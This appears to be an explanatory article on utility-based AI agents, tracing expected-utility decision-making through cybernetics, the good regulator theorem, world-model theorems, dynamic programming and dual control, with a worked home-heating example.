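# Utility-based agents in AI: the cybernetic and decision-theoretic designs and their history

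## The parts of an agent that maximises utility

A utility-based agent predicts the possible outcomes of each action available to it, scores those outcomes, and takes the action with the highest average score. In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives observations from an environment and sends actions back to it, such as a warehouse robot or a chess program. The scores come from a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent should prefer. Mathematicians and economists developed the theory of these functions in the first half of the twentieth century, mostly with human decisions in mind, and AI researchers later used it to design machines.

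Russell and Norvig (1995) included a diagram of that plan, captioned "A complete utility-based agent", in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of what became the standard AI textbook. A percept is what the agent's sensors receive from the environment at one moment, such as a temperature reading or a camera frame. It goes to memory, which keeps a running account of the situation. The world model uses this account to predict what will follow from an action. To do so, it needs to know how the world changes by itself and how the agent's actions change it. For every available action, the model passes its predicted outcomes to the utility function, which returns numbers. An action selector picks the action with the largest result. Actuators (a motor, a valve, a screen) carry out the choice, the environment changes, and the sensors pick up the change.

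Russell and Norvig also gave a skeleton program for one cycle of the loop. It updates memory with the new percept, chooses the best action, then updates memory again with that action. The second update matters because a controller with no record of having opened a valve would misinterpret the next temperature reading. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* points out that sensors can be noisy or broken, and that even a reliable reading may leave the state of the world ambiguous. This is one reason the model uses probabilities.

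### One decision in a heated house

Suppose a controller decides each evening whether to heat a house overnight. It has two actions, and the night can be cold or mild, so there are four possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets up the decision whether to carry an umbrella in the same way, with acts that the chooser controls and states of the world that the chooser doesn't control. Exactly one state must occur, so "cold" and "mild" must cover every possible night without overlapping. The householder has scored the four outcomes by weighing comfort against fuel.

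| | Cold night | Mild night | Expected utility if the chance of cold is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating on | 8 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Heating off | 0 | 9 | 6.3 |

At nine in the evening the sensors report the outdoor temperature and the air pressure. Memory adds the readings to those of earlier evenings, and from this record the world model puts the chance of a cold night at 0.3. The utility function supplies the four scores, and the action selector weights each score by its probability:

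Heating on: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9

Heating off: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.3

The heating stays off. The actuator leaves the boiler valve shut, memory records the decision, and in the morning new readings arrive.

The two weighted averages are expected utilities. In general, for an action a and a record h of everything that has happened so far,

EU(a | h) = Σ P(o | h, a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P comes from the world model and U is the utility function. If p stands for the chance of cold, heating is worth 5 + 3p and not heating is worth 9 − 9p. The lines cross at p = 1/3, and above that point the controller turns the heating on. It does not wait until cold is the likelier state: at p = 0.4 a mild night is still the better bet, yet heating wins by 6.2 to 5.4, because an unheated house on a cold night is so much worse than a little wasted fuel.

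On about three such evenings in ten, the house will get cold and the householder will complain, but the decision was still right given the evidence. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who crosses the Champs-Élysées to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen from an airliner. Crossing was still rational, because rationality depends on expected success given what the agent has perceived, and the man had perceived no sign of the falling door.

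The controller can calculate the value of better evidence. With a perfect forecast, it would heat on every cold night and no others, for an average utility of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.7. Its best average without the forecast is 6.3. A third action, "consult the forecast", would therefore be worth taking if it reduced utility by less than 2.4 points, and the controller could select it using its ordinary choice rule, without a separate rule for gathering information.

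### Histories, policies and rewards

Most agents act more than once, so their behaviour is described using histories and policies. An interaction history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write it as a₁e₁…aₜeₜ, where each a is an action and each e is the percept that followed. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the history. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) defines it as a mapping from every possible history to a probability distribution over actions. Textbook definitions often leave out past actions. For example, Roli's slides *Intelligent agents*, based on Russell and Norvig, define the mapping from percept histories to actions. The omission makes little difference if the agent never randomises, because the percepts then determine its past actions,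 but an agent that sometimes randomises needs the full history.

A utility function can score a whole history as well as a single night. A householder might mind two cold nights in a row far more than two a month apart, and a table that scores each night separately cannot represent that preference.

Reward differs from utility. A reward is a number that the agent receives from outside, as part of its percept, and tries to accumulate. Suppose the householder throws away the table and types a mark from 0 to 9 into the controller every morning. The controller now has to predict the marks. An agent of this kind is a reward maximiser. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* gives the quantity it maximises as the expected sum of rewards from the present step to some horizon, given the history and the policy. Wyeth and Hutter treat the agent's total reward, with later rewards discounted so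 that they count for less, as one of a great many utility functions over histories, most of which need no reward.

Somebody has to specify the householder's table by hand, a drawback that the morning marks avoid. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) names this as the main difficulty with utility functions, after giving the example of a chess agent with utility 1 for winning positions and −1 for losing ones. The chess function takes a line of code, but even the four numbers for the house rest on many unstated assumptions about whose comfort counts and what fuel costs this winter.

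### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

The choice rule needs more than a ranking of outcomes. If the score of an unheated cold night changes from 0 to −10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the expected score of not heating drops from 6.3 to 3.3 and the controller turns the heating on. The sizes of the gaps between scores therefore matter, which raises the question of where they could come from.

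The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published an answer in the 1940s. They started with preferences between lotteries and assumed no utility numbers. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. For example, "heating on" is a lottery with a 0.3 chance of a heated cold night and a 0.7 chance of a heated mild one. Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* groups the conditions on these preferences into three axioms.

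- The preferences form a complete and consistent order. For any two lotteries the chooser prefers one or is indifferent, and a chooser who ranks P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, ranks P at least as high as R.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. If a power cut is equally likely whatever the controller does, and would have the same result either way, the prospect of it should not alter the ranking of heating against not heating. This is the independence axiom.
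- No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. However bad a burst pipe may be, some chance of it is small enough to accept for the sake of a real improvement elsewhere.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the chooser ranks lottery Q at least as high as lottery P exactly when the expected value of u is at least as great under Q as under P. The proof constructs u by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, that the chooser would accept as an even exchange for it. In the heating table, the best outcome is an unheated mild night and the worst is an unheated cold one, so a score of 8 for a heated cold night means that the chooser is indifferent between that night for certain and a lottery with an 8/9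 chance of the best outcome and a 1/9 chance of the worst. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling every score and adding ten would change no decision.

So the numbers summarise preferences about risk. The theorem shows that a utility function can represent preferences that obey the axioms, as *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) explains to readers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. This is a mathematical fact about the pattern of preferences. It doesn't establish whether anything inside the agent stores that function or computes an average with it. Concluding that the agent really has the utility function requires a further premise that the axioms don't supply. *Day 2*, a set of notes from a Munich summer school, calls this premise the Reality Condition.

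### Design and description

A utility function can therefore enter the discussion in two quite different ways. In a design it is a working component: an engineer writes the table, and the machine consults it before acting. In a description an observer fits it to behaviour afterwards, and the machine may contain nothing of the sort. Russell and Norvig kept these apart in consecutive sentences, writing first that any rational agent "can be described as possessing a utility function" and then turning to an agent that has an explicit one. (How far the first claim stretches is a question for later.)

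Many decision theorists use expected utility only to describe an agent's preferences or choices. Lopez-Wild cites the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, who hypothesised that people behave as if they calculated expected utilities, and who would test this by whether it predicts people's choices. Lopez-Wild also quotes the philosopher James Joyce: "No sensible person should ever propose expected utility maximization as a decision procedure". The block diagram, however, is a decision procedure. The machine's preferences follow from its utility function, whereas Joyce treats a utility function as a record of preferences the agent already has. Some cognitive scientists go further and model parts of the human mind as really holding probabilities and utilities, but that is a hypothesis about mechanism and needs separate evidence.

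An agent's behaviour may reveal little about its utilities, as the heating controller shows. An observer who sees each evening's probability of cold and whether the heating comes on will soon find that the threshold is one third. The householder's table fits this threshold, but so does a table that gives 2 to a heated cold night, 1 to an unheated mild night and 0 to both other outcomes. The second table rates a heated mild night and an unheated cold night equally, whereas the householder put them five points apart. To tell the tables apart, the observer would need to see choices between lotteries that the controller never faces. The theorem assumes that the agent has preferences over all lotteries, including these.

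A third controller could have no scores, just the rule "heat if the chance of cold exceeds one third". In the terms that Roli takes from the textbook, all three controllers have the same agent function, the mapping from what they perceive to what they do, but different agent programs, the code that implements that mapping. The program can even be a lookup table. A complete table for noughts and crosses plays perfectly without representing any utilities, but Russell and Norvig estimate that the equivalent table for chess would have about 35¹⁰⁰ entries.

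The difference between the programs appears when circumstances change. If fuel becomes more expensive, a heated night might be worth two points less. In the explicit design, the householder lowers the two heating scores to 6 and 3, and the threshold automatically moves to one half. The controller with the bare rule keeps using a threshold of one third until someone recalculates it.

### The thermostat

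An ordinary thermostat also has a sensor and an actuator, and Roli's slides count it as an agent. Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents, Multi-Agent Systems, & Cybernetics* (2024), a slide deck that compares AI diagrams with control loops, divides the thermostat into a set point, a comparator, a thermometer and a furnace. The comparator checks the indoor temperature against the set point, say 68°F, and runs the furnace when the reading is too low. The thermostat doesn't predict tonight's weather or the furnace's effect on the room, and it never compares options. The resident weighs comfort against fuel, and turns the dial to 70°F if 68°F feels chilly.

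The Dubberly slides put rules, goals and utility where a thermostat has its set point, which obscures an important difference. A set point and a temperature reading are enough to determine what the furnace does, but a utility function also needs a model to supply the outcomes it scores. The slides do add a separate model to the loop when they cover prediction. However, if the evening forecast is wrong, a predictive controller leaves the house cold until its next decision, while a thermostat responds as soon as the room cools.

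How much forecasting a practical machine can do is debatable. In *Learning What to Value*, a Usenet thread about Daniel Dewey's paper of that name, Curt Welch argued that no practical AI would simulate the future before every move. He expected machines to learn from experience which action brings reward in which context, without looking ahead. Tyler (2011) replied that a machine could predict its own future sense inputs rather than physics, and could do so at the level of abstractions. It could also group actions into habits and evaluate its options only when it had something to decide. The heating controller already takes similar shortcuts by using two words to represent a night's weather and making one decision each evening.

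Tyler opened the thread by calling Dewey's idea "closely related" to his own "forecasting first" ideas. By then, Russell and Norvig's complete diagram was sixteen years old, and the theorem behind its choice rule was more than sixty years old. The historical question is who first combined a predictive model, a utility function and a rule for choosing between actions in a single loop with sensors and actuators, and when.

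## Feedback loops and internal models in cybernetics

Two works, written independently and published in 1943, explained how living things behave, one with the feedback loop and the other with the predictive model. Neither contained a utility function. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took up both ideas. The field got its name from a 1948 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and Tyler much later borrowed the name for "cybernetic diagrams" of agents.

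### Purpose as negative feedback

A thermostat is a feedback controller. It subtracts the measured temperature from the set point and runs the furnace until that difference, called the error, is gone. Engineers call this feedback negative because the action opposes the error. The thermostat works whether frost or an open window cooled the room, since either one lowers the measured temperature.

Such loops were already old in engineering. In Watt's governor, for example, a steam engine spins two weights, which move apart as the engine speeds up and so close the throttle. *The Birth of Cybernetics* credits wartime gunnery research with extending the idea from engineering to behaviour. Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that closes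 the gap between a current state and an intended one.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition, and as teleological if the remaining distance from that condition also controls it. A target-seeking torpedo's behaviour is purposeful, but a clock's is not, because its orderly motion is not directed to any final condition. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for the snake to correct by sight on the way. Talk of purposes had been discredited because it seemed to put a cause after its effect. An error signal avoids this problem because the error exists before the correction it triggers.

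Corrections can also increase the error. If a machine chasing a moving light turns too far, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots in the other direction, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control this kind of feedback.

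"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) also describes prediction. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. The feedback loop therefore included part of a world model from the start. But the cat extrapolates a single path for a single target. The 1943 scheme doesn't include weighing several possible paths by their probabilities, or comparing chasing this mouse with waiting for another.

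### The homeostat

If an electrician wires a furnace backwards, so that warmth switches it on, every correction increases the error. A kitten learns how close to sit to a fire without anyone setting its connections. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked what sort of machine could find its own correct connections.

Ashby, a British psychiatrist, used survival as the standard for correct behaviour. Every species has what he called essential variables, such as body temperature and blood glucose, which must stay within certain limits for the animal to live. Glucose, for instance, should make up between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent of the blood. Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. Ashby applied this test to shivering, to a cat's distance from the fire, and to the roof and brakes of a car.

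Ashby built the homeostat to test his reasoning. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The angle of the magnet determines the current the unit sends to the other three, so moving one magnet disturbs them all. Each connection has one component that sets which way the incoming current pushes the magnet and another that sets how hard. With some settings the magnets settle in the centre and return there after a nudge, while with others they keep moving away from it. Ashby called the magnets' positions "main variables" and kept the word "essential" for animals, but the positions also have limits, at about 45° from the centre.

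When a magnet in Ashby's homeostat passes its limit, a relay closes and a stepping switch moves that magnet's unit to a new group of settings. Each of the four units has a switch with 25 positions, so the whole machine has 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers, so the new settings do not depend on what pushed the magnet past its limit. The switch keeps stepping until the magnets return to the centre.

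In one trial with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand. The magnet ran past its limit, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable again when he removed it. Ashby compared this with an autopilot whose ailerons are connected in reverse. The autopilot would keep increasing every roll, whereas a homeostat would eventually reach a setting that levelled the plane.

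This search works without any information about the fault, but the homeostat changes nothing until a magnet has gone out of bounds, and it can test a setting only by running it. It also stops at the first stable setting, even if there are much better ones, because its limits separate acceptable states from unacceptable ones without ranking the acceptable ones.

### Loops that set the goals of other loops

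A thermostat's set point comes from outside its loop, but William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, proposed that most of a person's set points come from other loops. His book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) describes the nervous system as a hierarchy of loops. The lowest loops hold muscle tension at a set point. A loop one level up flexes the wrist only by changing the set points of many muscle loops at once. Successively higher loops control postures, changes such as a rising note in the voice, and sequences such as walking. Powers put principles and general ideas at the top, around the ninth level, though he had much less evidence for these than for the lower levels.

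When the resident feels chilly and turns up the thermostat, the chilly feeling is the error in a higher loop, and that loop's output is a new set point for the furnace. Powers's approach became known as perceptual control theory because each loop controls what it senses and lets its actions vary. For example, a driver in a gusty wind keeps adjusting the steering wheel so that the view of the road stays the same.

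Powers traced the highest reference values to genes, early experience and a learning process that reorganises the loops. In 1978 he placed himself between the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who explained apparent spontaneity as the effect of subtle forces on a mechanism, and Abraham Maslow, who wrote of "metamotivations". He also placed Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow in this middle ground, among others who had tried to deal with inner purposes.

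### What an error signal leaves out

Suppose one loop holds a house at 20°C and a second holds its fuel use at 10 kilowatt-hours a night. On a cold night, keeping the house at 20°C takes 30 kilowatt-hours, so the two loops conflict. One loop's error is in degrees and the other's is in kilowatt-hours, and neither loop has a way to weigh one against the other. Powers studied conflicts of this sort. When two strong loops pull the same quantity towards different values, both push as hard as they can and cancel each other out. The quantity then drifts somewhere in between, and neither loop corrects small disturbances. Powers thought people who want both to be agreeable and to stand up for themselves get stuck in the same way.

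A higher loop could move one of the two set points, but it would need a rule for how far. The householder's table of scores contains such a rule. Failing to heat on a cold night loses 8 points, twice as many as heating needlessly on a mild night.

Probabilities pose a separate problem for the feedback loop. At nine in the evening the room is at 20°C, so the error is zero whatever the forecast. The loop could work from a predicted error instead, but a single predicted error leaves out how uncertain the prediction is. For example, a night on which the unheated room will certainly fall to 12°C has the same expected error, 8 degrees, as one on which it is equally likely to fall to 4°C or stay at 20°C. But if the harm grows with the square of the error, it is 8² = 64 on the first night and averages ½ × 16² = 128 on the second. To distinguish the two nights, a controller needs the probability of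 each outcome and the harm it would cause. Engineers later supplied both under the name of optimal control.

### Craik's small-scale model

The homeostat can only test a setting by running it. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that organisms have a safer method. If an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions, it can try out alternatives on the model, choose the best, and react to a situation before it arises.

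Craik described three steps in which an organism translates an outside process into symbols, works from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an action or an expectation. An engineer who calculates the strains in a bridge does the same on paper, and can discover without building the bridge that the design would collapse. The model need not look like the original, as long as it works the same way in the respects that matter. One of Craik's examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that does not look like the sea.

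Craik's organism is closer to a utility-based agent than the cat is, because it compares alternatives. But Craik gave no measure for judging which alternative is best and no rule for weighing uncertain outcomes.

### The good regulator theorem

By 1970 many people had suggested that the brain models its environment, but only as a possibility. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that it must. In their setting, a system produces an event s, a regulator responds with r, and a fixed rule ψ gives the outcome z = ψ(r, s). In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird and the gun belong to the system, the regulator is in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. Disturbances such as the wind and the angle of the bird's flight make the task hard.

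Conant and Ashby considered error control primitive. If a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the body produce more heat. Ordinarily, though, the skin senses the icy air and the body starts to warm up before the blood cools. A regulator that responds only to errors, such as a thermostat, can never be perfect, because some error must occur before it acts. One that responds to the cause, such as the heating controller with its forecast, can in principle prevent the error altogether.

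Their measure of success is the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one response to each event, so that r = h(s) for some function h.

The house example shows how the proof works. Suppose 30 per cent of nights are cold and the controller can tell which ones. The room is comfortable if the controller heats it on a cold night or leaves the heating off on a mild one. Otherwise it is too cold or too warm.

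1. A regulator is a list of probabilities for each response to each event. Together with the frequencies of the events, the list determines the entropy of the outcomes. If the controller always heats on cold nights and tosses a coin on mild ones, the room is comfortable with probability 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 and too warm with probability 0.35. The entropy is 0.93 bits.
2. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another to the same event, with different outcomes. Shifting probability between the two responses can make the probabilities of those outcomes more unequal, and this always reduces entropy. If the controller leaves the heating off on more of the mild nights, so that the chance of comfort rises to 0.75, the entropy falls to 0.81 bits. So no optimal regulator mixes responses that lead to different outcomes.
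3. An optimal regulator might still mix responses that lead to the same outcome. Keeping just one of them changes nothing about the outcomes. Doing this for every event leaves one response for each, which is the function h. In the house, h is "heat if cold, don't if mild", and the entropy is zero.

In this theorem, "model" means only the function h, which need not predict or remember anything, or represent how one state of the system leads to the next. The two-line rule for the house qualifies. The function also need not distinguish between states. Suppose the controller can also open all the windows, which leaves the room too cold on any night. If it does this every night, the outcome never varies, so the entropy is zero and the regulator is optimal. By the theorem's standard, it is also a model of the weather, although it ignores the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the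 same objection in *General agents contain world models*, that the function could assign one action to every state. The window example also shows that entropy measures how predictable the outcomes are, whether or not they are desirable.

Even the word "every" in the title is too strong, because Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and describe these as unnecessarily complex. They still concluded that the brain must model its environment, and strong readings of the theorem persist. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025), for example, Alicea, Hough and colleagues take it to mean that a good regulator must contain a good approximation of its system. The 1970 proof doesn't establish this, though it may be sensible advice for designing AI.

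### Two theorems from 2025

The term "world model" is no more precise today. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use it for predictors of how an environment changes, for learned simulators, and for systems that generate observations and actions together. Two theorems from 2025 each replace the function h with a richer definition of a model.

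In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues try to account for the many simple artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. They assume that time passes in steps and nothing happens by chance. The agent's internal state determines its action, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the reading updates the agent's state. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states of agent and environment, such as all those in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one group of combined states that the system never leaves once it enters.

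The observer can then assign a belief to each internal state of the agent, namely the list of environment states that occur with it in that group. The theorem is that an agent regulates successfully exactly when these beliefs keep it within the good set and change consistently. They change consistently if they change like the beliefs of a person who knows how the environment works and rules out whatever the latest action and reading exclude, but who may also forget things.

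A thermostat might switch on at 19°C or below, switch off at 21°C or above, and otherwise stay as it is. If the room warms by one degree per step when the furnace is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off, the system can cycle forever through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. From "on", another step of heating must lead to 20 or 21. If the reading is 21, the thermostat switches off, and 21 is one of the temperatures included in the "off" belief.

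Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses the goal and the interpretation, and that the resulting model may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, is a good regulator because it holds a door open, but it has only one internal state and therefore a single belief that never changes. The theorem also covers a detective whose beliefs change with every clue, so having a model in this sense is no evidence of sophistication.

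Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume much more about the agent and get a much stronger result. Their world model is a set of transition probabilities, the chance of each next state after each action in each state. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent doesn't randomise, and it accepts goals as instructions. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

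Under these assumptions, an outsider can work out the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose that an hour of heating turns a cool room warm with unknown probability p. The agent can meet its goal in two ways. It can press button A and then heat a cool room fifty times with at most k successes, or press button B and do the same with more than k. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier result. If it switches from B to A as k passes 35, then p is about 35/50 = 0.7. The outsider never has to look inside the agent. The error of the estimate is at most

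√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

which is about 0.07 if p = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1. The bound shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals, although the estimate for a rare transition can still be several times too large or too small.

In an experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. A second theorem shows that deep goals are essential, because the probabilities cannot be recovered from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. For deep goals, the main theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

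*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that randomise and to environments that they cannot fully observe. The proof needs δ to be below one half, because an agent that only has to be half as good as the best could answer every bet by tossing a coin. In the extension to hidden states, the goals refer to the true states of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. If the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent may not need a model of the hidden states. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

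The two theorems from 2025 don't conflict. A doorstop does one job, so it has a model in the sense of Virgo and colleagues, but it fails at almost any other job, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply to it. The two groups seem to disagree about where the model is, since Virgo and colleagues attribute it partly to the observer and Richens and colleagues find it in the agent's policy. But the method of Richens and colleagues also depends on choices made from outside, because somebody has to decide what counts as a state and an action and write the goals in those terms. Once those choices are fixed, the probabilities are facts about the environment, and whether the agent's behaviour reveals them is also a matter of fact.

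Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's view that a designer must begin by building a model, whereas Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent cannot be trained without learning one. The latter conclusion opposes that of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. Both groups can be right, because a machine with one job can rely on regularities in its surroundings that would not help with a different job.

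Both theorems treat success as all or nothing, since the state is either in the good set or outside it, and the agent either achieves the goal or fails. Maximising the probability of a goal is the same as maximising expected utility with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. These two scores can't represent degrees of success, such as the householder's 5 and 8.

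## Choosing by expected cost or utility, from control theory to the AI textbook

A thermostat acts on the error it measures now. A controller with a limited supply of fuel also has to account for later nights, because fuel burned tonight won't be available tomorrow. In the 1950s, mathematicians and engineers began to replace the error signal with a total to optimise over time, such as discomfort and fuel use over a whole winter. Control engineers usually minimise a cost, while AI researchers maximise a reward or utility, but reversing the sign turns one problem into the other.

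### Bellman's equation

Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, argued that planning a series of decisions requires only a policy, which gives the decision for whatever state the system is in at the time. For example, thirty nights of heating, with two possible actions each night, allow about a billion sequences of decisions. Bellman objected that working out the return from every sequence and taking the best requires more information than necessary, because nobody needs to know tonight what they will do in three weeks.

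His method rests on what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that it led to. Suppose n decisions remain and the system is in state s. Action a brings an immediate score R(s, a) and leads to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). From s′ the best the agent can do is, by definition, the best return from n − 1 decisions, so

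V_n(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{n−1}(s′) ],

with V₀ = 0. In words, the value of a state is the score of the best action now plus the average value of where it leads. Solving the equation means starting with the last decision and working back.

Suppose the house has enough fuel to heat it for one night, and the next delivery comes after tomorrow night. The chance that tonight will be cold is 0.4. Tomorrow evening's forecast will put the chance of cold that night at either 0.8 or 0.2, and the two are equally likely. As before, heating is worth 5 + 3p and not heating is worth 9 − 9p, where p is the chance of cold.

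1. If there is fuel tomorrow, the controller heats when the forecast is 0.8 (7.4 against 1.8) and doesn't when it is 0.2 (7.2 against 5.6). The average is 7.3.
2. If the tank is empty tomorrow, the controller gets 1.8 or 7.2, an average of 4.5.
3. Heating tonight is therefore worth 6.2 + 4.5 = 10.7, and not heating is worth 5.4 + 7.3 = 12.7.

The heating stays off tonight, although turning it on would be better if tonight were the only night. Fuel in the tank tomorrow is worth 2.8 points, which raises tonight's threshold for heating from one third to about 0.57. The policy also does better than any fixed sequence. The best fixed sequence, "off tonight, on tomorrow", averages 11.9 because it heats tomorrow even if the forecast turns mild.

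The state has to include everything that matters for the future, here both the fuel level and the forecast. With ten fuel levels and ten possible forecasts, planning for thirty nights means evaluating an action 6,000 times instead of checking a billion sequences of actions. But each quantity added to the state multiplies the number of states, so this advantage quickly disappears in larger problems.

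One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one machine to work them. Suppose a run in Anaconda yields 100 kilograms with probability 0.6, a run in Bonanza yields 60 kilograms with probability 0.9, and a failed run destroys the machine. A single run has a higher expected yield in Anaconda (60 kilograms) than in Bonanza (54). But if one run is planned in each mine, starting in Bonanza yields 54 + 0.9 × 60 = 108 kilograms on average, while starting in Anaconda yields only 92.4. Bellman found a simple rule for this problem that compares each mine's expected gain with its expected loss. He also reported that Karlin and Shapiro had found a more complicated process for which the rule fails.

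Many agents have no final step from which to work backwards. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe the usual remedy, which is to multiply each score by a factor γ, below 1, once for every step into the future. A γ of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10 per cent chance that the process ends after each step. The calculation repeats until no value changes by more than a small amount ε from one round to the next. The resulting policy is then within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible, or 0.18 points for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

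### Estimating first, then acting

Bellman's equation assumes that the controller knows the current state. But real thermometers are noisy, and much of what matters about a house has no sensor. Engineers can deal with this in two separate steps when the system is linear (each new state is a weighted sum of the old state and the action, plus noise), the noise follows a normal distribution, and the cost is a sum of squares, such as the squared temperature error plus a multiple of the squared fuel use.

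The first step is to estimate the state with a Kalman filter, which weights a prediction and a reading by their reliability. If the model predicts 18°C with an error variance of 1 and the thermometer reads 20°C with an error variance of 3, the estimate is 18.5°C. The second step is to choose the action as if the estimate were the true state. With squared costs, Bellman's equation gives an action proportional to the distance from the target. Optimisation therefore leads back to acting on the error signal, and the costs determine how strongly the controller should respond to it.

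This result is the separation principle, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains why it holds. The expected squared distance of the true temperature from the target is the estimate's squared distance from the target plus the variance of the estimation error. A known dose of heat shifts the true temperature and the estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't change the error. No action can change the variance, so the controller only has to consider the estimate. A rigorous proof took some time. According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), early treatments often overlooked that a nonlinear control law can make the signals non-normal.

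The shortcut fails for the householder's scores, which are not a sum of squares. At p = 0.4, a controller that treated the more likely outcome, a mild night, as certain would leave the heating off and lose 0.8 points on average. The principle also fails if the action affects how much the controller can learn from its sensors. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) proves this for sensor readings that depend on the product of the state and the action.

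### Actions that teach

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum considered a controller with incomplete information about the system it controls. In *Dual control theory. I* (1960), he introduced the idea that a control action both moves the system and reveals how it responds. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), he described combining trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with actions that bring the system to the required state.

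*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) shows the difficulty in nearly the simplest possible case. In the house example, the room is 4 degrees too cold, and each unit of power to a new heat pump changes the temperature by b degrees. The controller's estimate of b has mean 1 and variance 9, because the installer may have connected the pump in reverse. The example leaves out the cost of power.

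A controller that treats the mean as certain applies 4 units. If b really is 1, the error vanishes, but averaged over the possible values of b the squared error is 144, far worse than the 16 from doing nothing. A cautious controller minimises the average. For a temperature error x, a mean μ and a variance σ², its action is

u = −μx / (μ² + σ²),

which is 0.4 units here and gives an average squared error of 14.4. Unfortunately, such a small dose teaches the controller little. If draughts and other disturbances have a variance of 4, the variance of b drops only from 9 to about 6.6, whereas the reckless 4 units would have cut it to about 0.24. As the uncertainty grows, the cautious action shrinks towards zero and learning stops. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

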